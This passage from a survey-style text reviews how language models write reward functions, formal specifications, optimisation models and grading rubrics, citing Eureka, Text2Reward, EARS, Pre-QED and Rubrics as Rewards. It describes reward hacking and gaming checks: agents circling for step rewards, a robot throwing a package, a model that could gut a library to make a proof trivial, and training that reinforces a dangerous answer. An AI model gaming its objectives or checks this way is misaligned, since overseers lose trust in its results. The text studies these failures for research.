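*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example of a language model writing reward functions. For each task, GPT-4 wrote five batches of 16 candidate rewards, and the researchers ran this search five times, for a total of up to 400 candidates. Many first attempts contained bugs, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. GPT-4 also received a training report showing how each term of the reward changed as the agent learned, which helped it choose which terms to revise. Without those details, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

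One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In simplified form, an early version was:

```
turned = exp(-20 × rotation error)
reward = turned + distance from object to nearest fingertip
```

After feedback, it became:

```
turned = exp(-30 × rotation error)
near   = exp(-10 × distance from object to nearest fingertip)
spin   = exp(-5 × (spin speed - 0.5)) if spin speed > 0.5, else 0
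reward = 0.5 × turned + 0.3 × near - 0.2 × spin
```

The early version mistakenly rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. The revision rewards closeness with the term exp(−10 × distance), which is 1 when the distance is 0 and shrinks as the distance grows. It also makes the reward for turning stricter and adds a penalty for spinning the object.

The new penalty is also odd, because it almost disappears when the hand spins the object much too fast. It subtracts almost 0.2 from the reward when the speed is just above 0.5, but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. A person reading the code might well question this line, but nobody has to read it. The loop keeps whichever reward function produces the best agent, whether or not every line makes sense.

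### Three systems from 2023

The earliest of the three systems gave the language model the least freedom. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose the settings for a list of ready-made reward terms. One term penalises the difference between a robot's body height and a target height, and the model sets the target and the penalty's weight. A planning program then finds movements that score well, quickly enough for a person to watch and correct the robot as it moves. A four-legged robot learned to stand up and moonwalk from four successive instructions.

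Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks, nine on the four-legged robot and eight on an arm with a dexterous hand. Their system solved 90 per cent of them, against 50 per cent for a version in which the model could only combine fixed skills such as walking or closing the hand. Some instructions required interpretation, as when the system was told that it was early morning and the robot should head towards the sun, and had to make the robot face east. Yu and colleagues did not compare their rewards with human-written ones, and they acknowledge that goals like "walk gracefully" are hard to put into words.

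In the full system, one model describes the motion in words and another turns the description into code. When the researchers left out the description, the model often wrote code that rewarded opening the drawer but not moving the hand towards the handle. That reward specifies the goal correctly but doesn't guide the robot towards it.

In *Text2Reward*, first released in 2023, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the whole reward and compared the results with expert-tuned rewards. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, robots trained on the model's rewards had similar or better success rates and learning speeds than robots trained on the experts' rewards. The system also taught six movements for which no expert reward existed, including a backflip, which Christiano and colleagues had taught from human comparisons. The researchers judged these movements from videos and counted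 94 to 100 per cent of attempts as successful.

Xie and colleagues also had people watch the trained robots and comment on them. The instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up it should be. Someone who saw the result could say which way they wanted, and the model rewrote the reward to match. Similarly, a person who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not think to say that it should pull the handle rather than the edge of the door.

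Eureka had the largest comparison, with 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. Ma and colleagues report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. Their detailed results show that this figure includes ties, since Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in another, or 24 of 29 in total. The experts had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. But Eureka had hundreds of attempts at each task, and it chose among them using the same measure that the researchers then used to compare it with the experts.

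### A measure of success that people had already written

Eureka needs that measure, which Ma and colleagues call the *fitness function*, F. If A(R) is the policy that results from training on a reward R, the search looks for the R that makes

F(A(R))

as large as possible. On the 20 two-handed tasks, F is simply 1 if the robots succeed and 0 if they fail. The benchmarks' designers had written F for every task before the search began.

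The language model's job is to add reward shaping that helps the agent learn. Most of Booth's participants got this wrong in Hungry Thirsty. If F had been the number of steps on which the agent was fed, a system like Eureka could have tried hundreds of sets of four numbers and kept the best.

Eureka is therefore strong evidence that language models can write helpful rewards, but much weaker evidence that they can capture what people intend, because people had already put their intentions into F. Eureka's rewards mostly correlated weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively but still produced robots that performed better. This makes sense if a reward only has to guide learning, because it can do that without resembling the goal.

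Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want. In a separate test, a person taught a simulated humanoid to run by writing comments on each attempt. Twenty people new to the project then compared videos of this runner with videos of one trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the runner that had learned from the comments. It was a little slower, but its gait looked safer and more stable, so F had evidently left out something people could see.

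### Racing without a fitness function

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) removed the fitness function in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, pointing out that writing one is not necessarily easier than writing the reward itself. Their agent had to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, and nobody had a formula for sportsmanship. They compared it with GT Sophy, an agent that beats top human players using a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

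In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the system trained an agent on each of five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the five agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and one of the researchers commented on the winner. The researchers ran this process ten times. A final agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten runs produced a valid agent, and three of those agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three runs produced a valid agent and only one beat GT Sophy. The invalid agents mostly collided too much or left the track too often.

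The automatic comparisons were fairly good. GPT-4.1 agreed with people who knew the game 74 per cent of the time, while those people agreed with one another 79 per cent of the time. The person's comments may have mattered more because they explained what was wrong, whereas a comparison only identifies the better option.

The system was meant to discard bad rewards before training agents on them, because training takes a lot of compute. It used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well each new reward agreed with the comparisons made so far, and trained agents only on the five rewards that agreed best. Ma and colleagues later tested this filter and found that it needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than chance at predicting which agents would win. Each round added ten comparisons, one for each pair of the five agents, so the filter had none in the first round and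 only 30 in the last.

So few comparisons are not enough to identify the better reward reliably. Suppose that one reward would agree with 70 per cent of comparisons in the long run and another with 60 per cent, and that the comparisons are independent. With ten comparisons, the better reward scores higher only about 60 per cent of the time. This rises to about 75 per cent with 30 comparisons and about 92 per cent with 100. The filter may well be useful in a longer search, but it probably contributed little to these results.

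The rewards that GPT-4o wrote were also less varied than they looked. When the researchers reweighted each reward's terms to match one of the best rewards as closely as possible, its correlation with that reward was nearly 1. This suggests that GPT-4o had chosen similar terms each time, and that the rewards differed mainly in their weights.

### Written comments as a source of reward

People's comments can also shape a reward without the model writing any code. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) argue that it is often easier to criticise an outcome than to state a goal precisely. They recruited 26 people to teach an agent a path across a small grid. Only the participants could see the path. After each attempt, the participants wrote a comment such as "Go above the clock", and a language model turned it into labels for particular squares.

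The agent initially gave each square a 50 per cent probability of being on the path. One positive label raised this to 75 per cent, and one negative label lowered it to 25 per cent. After four comments, agents taught this way made fewer mistakes than agents that learned from comparisons between two attempts, provided the participants had received advice on phrasing. In the early rounds they also did better than agents that received the true reward for every square they visited. Unlike those rewards, a comment can point to a square the agent has never visited.

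The advice on phrasing mattered because the language model wasn't given everything the participants could see. One participant told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, but the model had information about neither, only about landmarks such as the clock. The participants could also see the correct path, so the experiment measures how well the model translated their comments, not whether people know what they want.

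### How machine-written rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked at why a language model's first attempt so often goes wrong. Most of their tasks were puzzles on a grid. In DoorKey, for example, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They found three kinds of failure in rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic:

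- *Reward flooding*, in which small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, so 50 steps in a circle earned a full point. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5 per cent of the time.
- *Interface errors*, in which the code misunderstands the simulator, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions or by using information the simulator doesn't provide.
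- *Weak shaping*, in which the rewards for intermediate steps are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer and harder to tell apart from a failure of training.

Reward flooding is the mistake that kept the CoastRunners boat in its lagoon, and language models can evidently make it as easily as people. Adding a bad reward can also be worse than adding none. On a task that involved crossing a gap in lava, agents succeeded 64 per cent of the time with only the game's own reward and 38 per cent of the time with Haiku's first attempt at a reward added.

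Many of these mistakes are easy to fix. On a large version of DoorKey, agents succeeded 2 per cent of the time without extra rewards, 58 per cent with Haiku's first attempt at a reward and 98 per cent after Haiku revised it using diagnoses from short training runs. With a reward written by a person, they succeeded 100 per cent of the time. On another puzzle, KeyCorridor, agents succeeded 87 per cent of the time with the revised reward and 29 per cent with the person's, although the results for the revised reward varied a lot between runs.

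The diagnoses probably explain only part of the improvement. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the model a full description of the simulator and a list of common mistakes before its first attempt. Interface errors then disappeared, so they had come largely from missing information. First attempts by DeepSeek V4 Pro led to 99.5 per cent success on DoorKey, and those by Claude Opus 5 led to 84 per cent on KeyCorridor. Revision raised Opus 5's score on KeyCorridor to 99.9 per cent, but none of the six differences measured across three models and two puzzles was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

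The diagnoses also depended on a measure of success. One rule flagged reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 per cent. That rule makes sense for a puzzle, but the simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. The model responded by repeatedly removing reward terms that had been helping. On the hopping task, agents trained on its rewards scored 525, while agents trained for the same total time on the simulator's own reward scored 882.

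### Robots that succeed but ignore the instructions

A reward can also score well on the measure of success and still miss what the person asked for. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The reward that Eureka found led the robot to throw the package to the target. The measure of success depended only on where the package ended up, so throwing counted as much as pushing.

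The researchers' own system, the Reward Design Agent, splits the instruction into smaller steps and has GPT-5 watch videos of each trained robot. GPT-5 scores every step, explains what went wrong and rewrites the reward. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate how well the final behaviour matched the instructions, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On four whole-body tasks for the humanoid, the new system's robots averaged 0.70 and Eureka's averaged 0.47, although Eureka's succeeded slightly more often. Robots trained on the benchmark's human-written rewards averaged 0.25. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two automatic systems did almost equally well.

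On the package task, an early robot reached the target every time but pushed the box by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 detected that the robot's hands were barely touching the box. The reward for hand contact had averaged the two hands, so a left hand pressing at strength 0.5 and a right hand not touching the box still scored 0.25. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box by the weaker of the two contacts, which in that case is 0. Over several revisions, the match with the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

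However, the instruction that Lee and colleagues print for this example doesn't mention hands, and a robot that leans on a box while pushing it does maintain contact. GPT-5 added the requirement to use both hands when it split the instruction into steps, and then enforced it. Most people would probably agree that the instruction meant this, but no one asked them. The ratings from GPT-4.1 can't confirm this either, because another model from the same company may read the same requirement into the instruction.

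### Setting the weights without a simulator

In medicine or public policy, training an agent on every candidate reward and watching what it does may be too slow or dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, propose a method called EARS for such cases. EARS takes a written description of the task and the objective, and a list of what the agent can observe. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what might matter and write code to measure it. For pandemic lockdown rules, they might measure the share of people in critical condition and how strict the rules are.

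The method then invents outcomes by picking a total for each measure at random, and asks which of two outcomes is better. Suppose outcome A has 2 units of critical illness and 8 of strictness, while outcome B has 5 of illness and 3 of strictness. If c is the cost of a unit of illness and s the cost of a unit of strictness, a preference for A means that

2c + 8s < 5c + 3s, so s < 0.6c.

One answer therefore rules out every weighting in which strictness is penalised more than 0.6 times as heavily as illness. Further answers narrow the range, and the questions are about the pairs whose ranking varies most across the remaining weightings. In the version closest to practical use, a language model reads the written description and answers the questions, though a person could answer them instead.

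Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on lockdown rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two objectives for each. They measured how closely each reward's ranking of 500 simulated outcomes matched that of a hidden true reward, where 1 is perfect agreement. For an insulin objective that put health risks first, a model that wrote a reward directly from the description scored 0.27 on average, and EARS scored 0.85. A more detailed description, written by a model that had read the true reward's code, didn't improve the scores, which were 0.21 and 0.84.

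Writing the reward directly worked very well for simple objectives. With the detailed description, it scored 1.00 on a traffic objective that consisted only of average speed. EARS usually did better on objectives that involved a trade-off, but with the more realistic description it did worse on a traffic objective that balanced speed against safe distances.

The insulin result suggests that language models have something like a specification gap of their own. Given the same description, the same model did much better when it compared outcomes than when it wrote the weights. EARS may also have benefited from the long discussion about what to measure, so the comparisons may not explain the whole gain. No people took part, and the researchers did not train agents on the finished rewards. The 500 outcomes came from agents learning from the true reward, so the scores are weak evidence of what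 an optimiser would find if it pursued EARS's reward.

### Where the gap moves

Language models can now do much of the programming needed to turn a clear goal into a usable reward. They can choose relevant quantities, write working code that uses them, and revise the code until an agent learns. If a simulator can check the goal, such as whether a drawer is open, this may be all the help a person needs.

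When goals are less definite, much of the difficulty shifts to choosing which reward to keep. Eureka used the benchmarks' fitness function to choose, while the Gran Turismo work used a model's comparisons and one researcher's comments. The Reward Design Agent relied on GPT-5's interpretation of videos, and EARS relied on a model's answers about imaginary outcomes. None of these methods shows that the reward given to the optimiser matches the person's objective.

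Moving the problem can still make it easier. A measure of success only has to recognise good finished behaviour, not guide a robot that can barely stand. People who know nothing about reinforcement learning can often provide such a measure, or watch the robot and comment instead.

But someone who tries three rewards by hand will probably never encounter a rare fault in the measure, whereas an automatic search through 400 may well find a reward that exploits it, and will then rank that reward above ones that produce the intended behaviour. A person who watches the winning robot throw a package can see the fault and correct it. With lockdown rules or months of insulin doses, the fault may cause harm before anyone notices it, so the measure has to be right before the policy is used.

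## Turning requests into formal specifications and optimisation models

A machine can check much more about a computer program or a calculation than about a robot. A *formal specification* defines in exact logic which results are correct, and a proof can show that a program meets it for every possible input. If a language model turns a request into a formal specification, people no longer have to judge the program one output at a time. They still have to judge the specification, which may be too strict and reject correct results, or too loose and accept wrong ones.

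Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification is "the output is in order". For the input [5, 2, 2], the correct output [2, 2, 5] passes. So does an empty list, because it has no items that could be out of order. A program that always returns an empty list therefore meets this specification perfectly. To rule it out, the specification also has to require that the output holds the same items:

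1. No item is larger than the one after it.
2. Every number appears as many times in the output as in the input.

Together, these conditions describe sorting exactly, but a small error in either would make the description wrong. Condition 1 would be too strict if it required every item to be smaller than the next, because it would reject [2, 2, 5]. If condition 2 required only that the same numbers appear, it would be too loose and allow [2, 5].

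Experts can miss requirements that a specification leaves out. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it, because it didn't also require the result to include every shared element.

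### Measuring both failures

Researchers can measure both failures if they already have a correct program. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, did this for *postconditions*, statements that must be true of a program's output. They had language models write postconditions from plain descriptions of 164 small Python problems. They then ran a reference solution on hundreds of test inputs per problem, and any postcondition that rejected one of its outputs was too strict. To measure looseness, they ran deliberately broken programs and calculated

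score = broken programs rejected / broken programs tried.

For example, one broken sorting program returns an empty list, another drops repeated numbers, and a third returns its input unchanged. The condition "the output is in order" rejects only the third, so it scores 1/3. Adding condition 2 raises the score to 3/3.

To get broken programs, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and kept those that failed a test. This gave too few for some problems, so they asked for 200 more, each with an error. Postconditions caught the deliberate errors more easily than the accidental ones, so a score based only on deliberate errors would be too high.

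Prompts that produced more correct postconditions tended to produce ones that missed more broken programs. When GPT-4 was asked to describe everything a program should do, 63 per cent of its postconditions were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85 per cent of broken programs on average. When it was asked for only one aspect of the program's behaviour, 77 per cent were correct, but those rejected only 52 per cent of broken programs on average. The postconditions also caught 64 of 525 historical bugs in Java projects.

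Newer models write better specifications, but someone who wants new software has no reference solution to test them against. Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for translating a user's informal aims into specifications that a machine can check, and considers validating these specifications the main bottleneck, since only the user can judge whether they are right. For example, a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could call for [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and a model could formalise the wrong reading and still prove that its code satisfies it. Lahiri suggests starting with a few example outputs where misreadings are likely, and writing full logical specifications where reliability matters more.

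### Specifications for real software

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) moved from small exercises to 500 reported problems in real Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes that passed hidden tests for 85.0 per cent of the problems. An audit found that nearly a third of these passing fixes (26.8 per cent of the 500 problems) behaved differently from the developers' own fixes on at least one input, although some of the differences may involve behaviour that the report never mentioned.

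Opus 4.8 did not improve when it had to write a formal specification first, but giving it a correct one raised its success rate by ten points, to 95.1 per cent, averaged over three proof tools. About three of those points probably came from learning which functions to change, since that alone raised the rate to 88.2 per cent. The correct specifications also drew on the developers' fix, so they may have contained information about the intended behaviour that was missing from the report. With a specification in structured English, the success rate on the hidden tests was even higher, at 97.8 per cent, but it fell to 80.0 per cent when solutions also had to pass an audit. With formal specifications, requiring a proof lowered the rate by less than one point, though this comparison is rough because the two checks differ.

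Other language models audited the specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote, and 56 per cent passed. While 3.9 per cent allowed a faulty version of the functions they described and 13.1 per cent rejected correct behaviour, the more common problem, in 42.5 per cent of cases, was that the specification left out part of what the fix had to do. For example, a specification can describe one function exactly and still be too loose if the fix must also change two others.

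Writing the proof is now the safer part for a language model. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because a small, reliable program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof. *SpecGuard* (2026) audits 99 wrong verdicts from a system that uses formal specifications to find faulty coding tasks. It traces 69 per cent of them to errors in matching the meaning of a specification with that of a test, and none to proof checking.

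A proof checker doesn't test whether a valid proof is about the right statement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is never met, so the false step became provable. The paper also cites an agent that wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The software accepted 89.5 per cent of them, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original.

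### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Proofs like these used to take years of expert work. The system avoids the need for a new specification by reusing tests that developers had already written, as Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain:

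1. It takes a *fuzz harness*, a short program that feeds random data to a library to see whether it crashes.
2. It compiles the harness and the library into one program, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
3. It automatically generates the theorem that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
4. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate program checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the new version.

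Claude could in principle make the theorem easier to prove by rewriting a library so that it does almost nothing. To discourage this, the system penalises changes to the code and logs them for audit.

The proofs cover every input up to the size limit, which random testing could not do, but they cover only the way the harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library for reading data, whose harness opens a source, reads from it once and closes it. The read function has a bug because it limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program makes two 40-byte reads, the second read starts with 24 bytes left and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness never makes a second read, so the proof that it cannot crash is correct even though the library still has the bug.

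Lim and colleagues found that the harnesses for 29 of the libraries used an average of 22.1 per cent of the available functions. They had AI agents write broader harnesses that call functions in any permitted order, which raised the average to 89.3 per cent. They have published the broader harnesses as a challenge for others to prove, since the proofs will be much harder.

Even a proof that covered every use of a library would establish only that it doesn't crash, which is also true of a sorting program that always returns an empty list. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules for how software should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

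### Who checks the specification

A proof shows that the code meets the specification, but someone still has to check that the specification matches what people wanted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude proved the theorem in 13 million lines of checkable code. The specification is easy to check in this case because the theorem fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries.

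Software specifications are much longer. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the other agents' proofs had to match the approved version. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. That is 250 times less to review, but still enough that reviewers could miss a mistake. In one disputed case, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that a cryptographic library rounded numbers correctly while its specification rounded them wrongly. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the developers had assumed that the two matched instead of proving it.

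If a working version of the software already exists, researchers can test a specification against it. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), its results on more than 1.7 million random programs matched the standard interpreter's in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

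New software has no such standard. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that a proof can show that a program meets its written requirements, but not that those requirements match what people want or that the formal model matches the real world. GitHub Next's prototype *PDD Kit* (2026) divides the work along these lines, with a team reviewing and signing off the intended behaviour and a proof replacing most of the line-by-line code review.

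### Fair shifts, written two ways

Many business requests call for a plan instead of a computer program. A language model can turn such a request into a *mathematical program*, which has variables for the decisions, an objective to minimise or maximise, and constraints that every plan must satisfy. A *solver* then finds the best plan.

Suppose the manager of an all-night café asks for the cheapest fair rota for Ana and Ben. There are four day shifts of 6 hours and two night shifts of 12 hours. After each night shift the café pays for a taxi home, which costs £10 for Ana and £40 for Ben. The variables are the number of day shifts (d) and night shifts (n) that each person works, all of them whole numbers of at least 0:

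minimise 10n_Ana + 40n_Ben

subject to d_Ana + d_Ben = 4 and n_Ana + n_Ben = 2

The model still needs a constraint for "fair", and there are at least two reasonable choices:

| Meaning of "fair" | Extra constraint | Ana | Ben | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of shifts | d_Ana + n_Ana = d_Ben + n_Ben | 1 day, 2 nights (30 hours) | 3 days (18 hours) | £20 |
| Equal hours | 6d_Ana + 12n_Ana = 6d_Ben + 12n_Ben | 2 nights (24 hours) | 4 days (24 hours) | £20 |

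Under either definition, the solver's cheapest rota has Ana working every night. The manager may not realise until they see the rota that fairness should include sharing the nights, which would raise the taxi bill to £50.

### How accurate the models are

Benchmarks for this task usually compare only the value of the best plan, which here is the taxi bill. *OptiMind* (2025), for example, counts an answer z as correct if

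|z − z*| / (|z*| + 1) < 10⁻⁶,

where z* is the reference value. Both rotas cost £20, so a benchmark that intended equal hours would also accept equal numbers of shifts. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) accepts a matching value whether or not the variables have to be whole numbers, so a model that allowed half a shift could pass too.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey from June, lists the best reported accuracy on several benchmarks:

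| Benchmark | Type of problem | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | Simple textbook-style problems | 97.3% |
| MAMO-Complex | Harder problems | 85.8% |
| IndustryOR | Real industrial problems | 57% |
| RetailOpt-190 | Retail problems with several interacting constraints | 31.1% |

According to the survey, 15 to 54 per cent of the reference answers in these benchmarks are wrong, with IndustryOR the worst. Wrong answers can lower a score as well as raise it, so the scores may not be the optimistic upper bounds the survey takes them to be. If 54 of IndustryOR's 100 answers were wrong, a system that modelled every problem correctly would score only 46 per cent. The RetailOpt-190 result is more reliable because people checked its solutions by hand.

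Optimisation software reports some errors before it solves anything. *NLData2Opt* (2026) finds such errors in models that use a quantity they never defined or supply data for one that doesn't exist. An error of meaning triggers no such report and shows up only as a different final value, if it changes the value at all. A correct model may still take too much time or memory to solve, which *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) tests on 561 tasks.

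*Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) proposes scoring the parts of an optimisation model as well as its final answer. For the café, this could reveal that a constraint counts shifts instead of hours. But the scoring requires a reference model to compare against, and whoever wrote that model would already have had to decide what "fair" means.

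## Written criteria scored by a language model

Instead of choosing a constraint for "fair", the café manager could have a language model score how fair each rota looks. A model that scores outputs against instructions or criteria written in ordinary words is called a *language-model judge*. It can work from a single sentence, a set of principles or a *rubric*, which is a list of written criteria, often weighted. The optimiser still receives a number, so the judge's interpretation of "fair" becomes the stated objective.

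### From criteria to a training signal

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give good first-aid advice, and one of the training questions is how to treat a small burn. The rubric below uses weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025): 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. A judge reads three answers and decides which criteria each one meets.

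| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests covering the burn with cling film | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending ice or butter | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria, so answer A gets 2.6/2.9. Answer A is short and sound, but B omits the most important step. Answer C makes every point on the list, but it is very long and also tells the reader to burst any blisters with a needle, which risks infection. No criterion mentions blisters, so C gets full marks.

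A common training method called GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each score with the others:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The scores have an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives A an advantage of about 0.3, B −1.4 and C 1.0. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so it most strongly reinforces C, the answer with the dangerous advice.

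### Early versions

The simplest method is to ask the language model one yes-or-no question. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of a task, the user's objective and an account of what an agent had just done, then asked whether the agent had met the objective. The agent received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. In one of their games, someone proposes how to split a sum of money and the agent accepts or refuses on the user's behalf. A user who would refuse anything under 30 per cent may not know that figure, but can point to one offer and explain what is wrong with it. GPT-3 needed only one such example, with its explanation, to label other offers accurately. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by an average of 32 per cent.

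Across three kinds of game, this method trained agents to follow the user's objective 35 per cent more accurately, on average, than the simpler methods it was compared with. But the agents had almost nothing to exploit in these games. In the money-splitting game, GPT-3 judged 50 offers in advance, and the researchers reused its saved answers as rewards. The agent could only accept or refuse an offer, so it could not write anything to sway GPT-3.

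A model can also score images of the behaviour instead of a written account of it. CLIP scores how well an image matches a sentence, and in 2023 researchers used this score as the reward for training a simulated humanoid. A sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" was enough to teach it to kneel, and other sentences taught it to do the splits and sit in the lotus position. People did not have to compare pairs of video clips, as they did to teach the backflip. The humanoid did not learn to stand on one leg or cross its arms, and it learned to kneel only with the largest available version of CLIP.

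Anthropic had already used written principles to train a chatbot. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a model that would turn down harmful requests and explain why, without people having to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the response more likely to come from "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". Training had two stages:

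1. A model answers a provocative request, criticises its own answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. The researchers train a model on the rewritten answers.
2. That model writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the better of each pair under a randomly chosen principle. About 183,000 of these choices, together with 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness, train a reward model, which then supplies the reward.

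Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human judgements of harm. Bai and colleagues also wanted an objective that people could read, since nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* likewise argues that written principles make a system's values easier to understand and adjust.

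However, the optimiser doesn't use the principles directly. Bai and colleagues describe the reward model as a distillation of "LM interpretations of a set of principles", so the chatbot learns to score well with one network that predicts how another would interpret them. When they trained the chatbot for too long, it became overly harsh or told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its replies to provocative requests. Using that phrase once could well fit a principle about a polite and friendly person, but the principle's writers surely didn't want it in most replies.

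### A rubric for every question

Sixteen principles don't specify what a good answer about burns should contain, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged the answers of the model being trained against these rubrics.

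The best version of this method improved results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, by up to 31 per cent compared with a judge that simply rated answers from 1 to 10. In a smaller experiment on the same benchmark, the simple ratings led to a score of 23.9 per cent, rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers to 32.0 per cent, rubrics written by people to 34.8 per cent, and rubrics that a model wrote with reference answers to 35.9 per cent. A model that can consult a good answer can apparently write criteria about as useful as an expert's, which is some of the best evidence for premise 4 outside robotics.

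The HealthBench figures may be too high, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results. A model that had only learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly would score well too. But the same method also raised scores by 7 per cent on multiple-choice science questions, where a grader's biases hardly matter.

Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument that checking only the final answer would miss.

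### The case for leaving objectives in words

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that handwritten numerical rewards are becoming obsolete. Their example is a team of robots that should "collaborate efficiently". To a person, this means dividing up the work sensibly, handing things over smoothly and recovering when something goes wrong. A weighted sum of finished tasks and collisions leaves most of that out. The same instruction can also apply equally well to two robots in a warehouse or twenty in a hospital, whereas someone would have to retune the weights. Another advantage is that people who can't read code can understand a written instruction and object to it.

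Their evidence is weaker than their thesis. They propose experiments to test their claims but report no results, and they rely mainly on systems like Eureka, which still turn the sentence into numerical code and depend on a human-written fitness function. They also admit that different models may produce very different rewards from the same instruction, such as "agents should cooperate".

Gunjal and colleagues compared adding up fixed weights with showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating. The single rating did better overall, evidently because a judge reading the criteria together could recover something the fixed weights had lost. But their results also suggest that broad criteria may convey little, since training worked less well when every question had the same general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, than when each had a specific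 rubric. A stronger model had to spell out what "correct" meant for each question. A better judge might need less of this help, but it would then be supplying more of the objective itself.

### Whose reading becomes the objective

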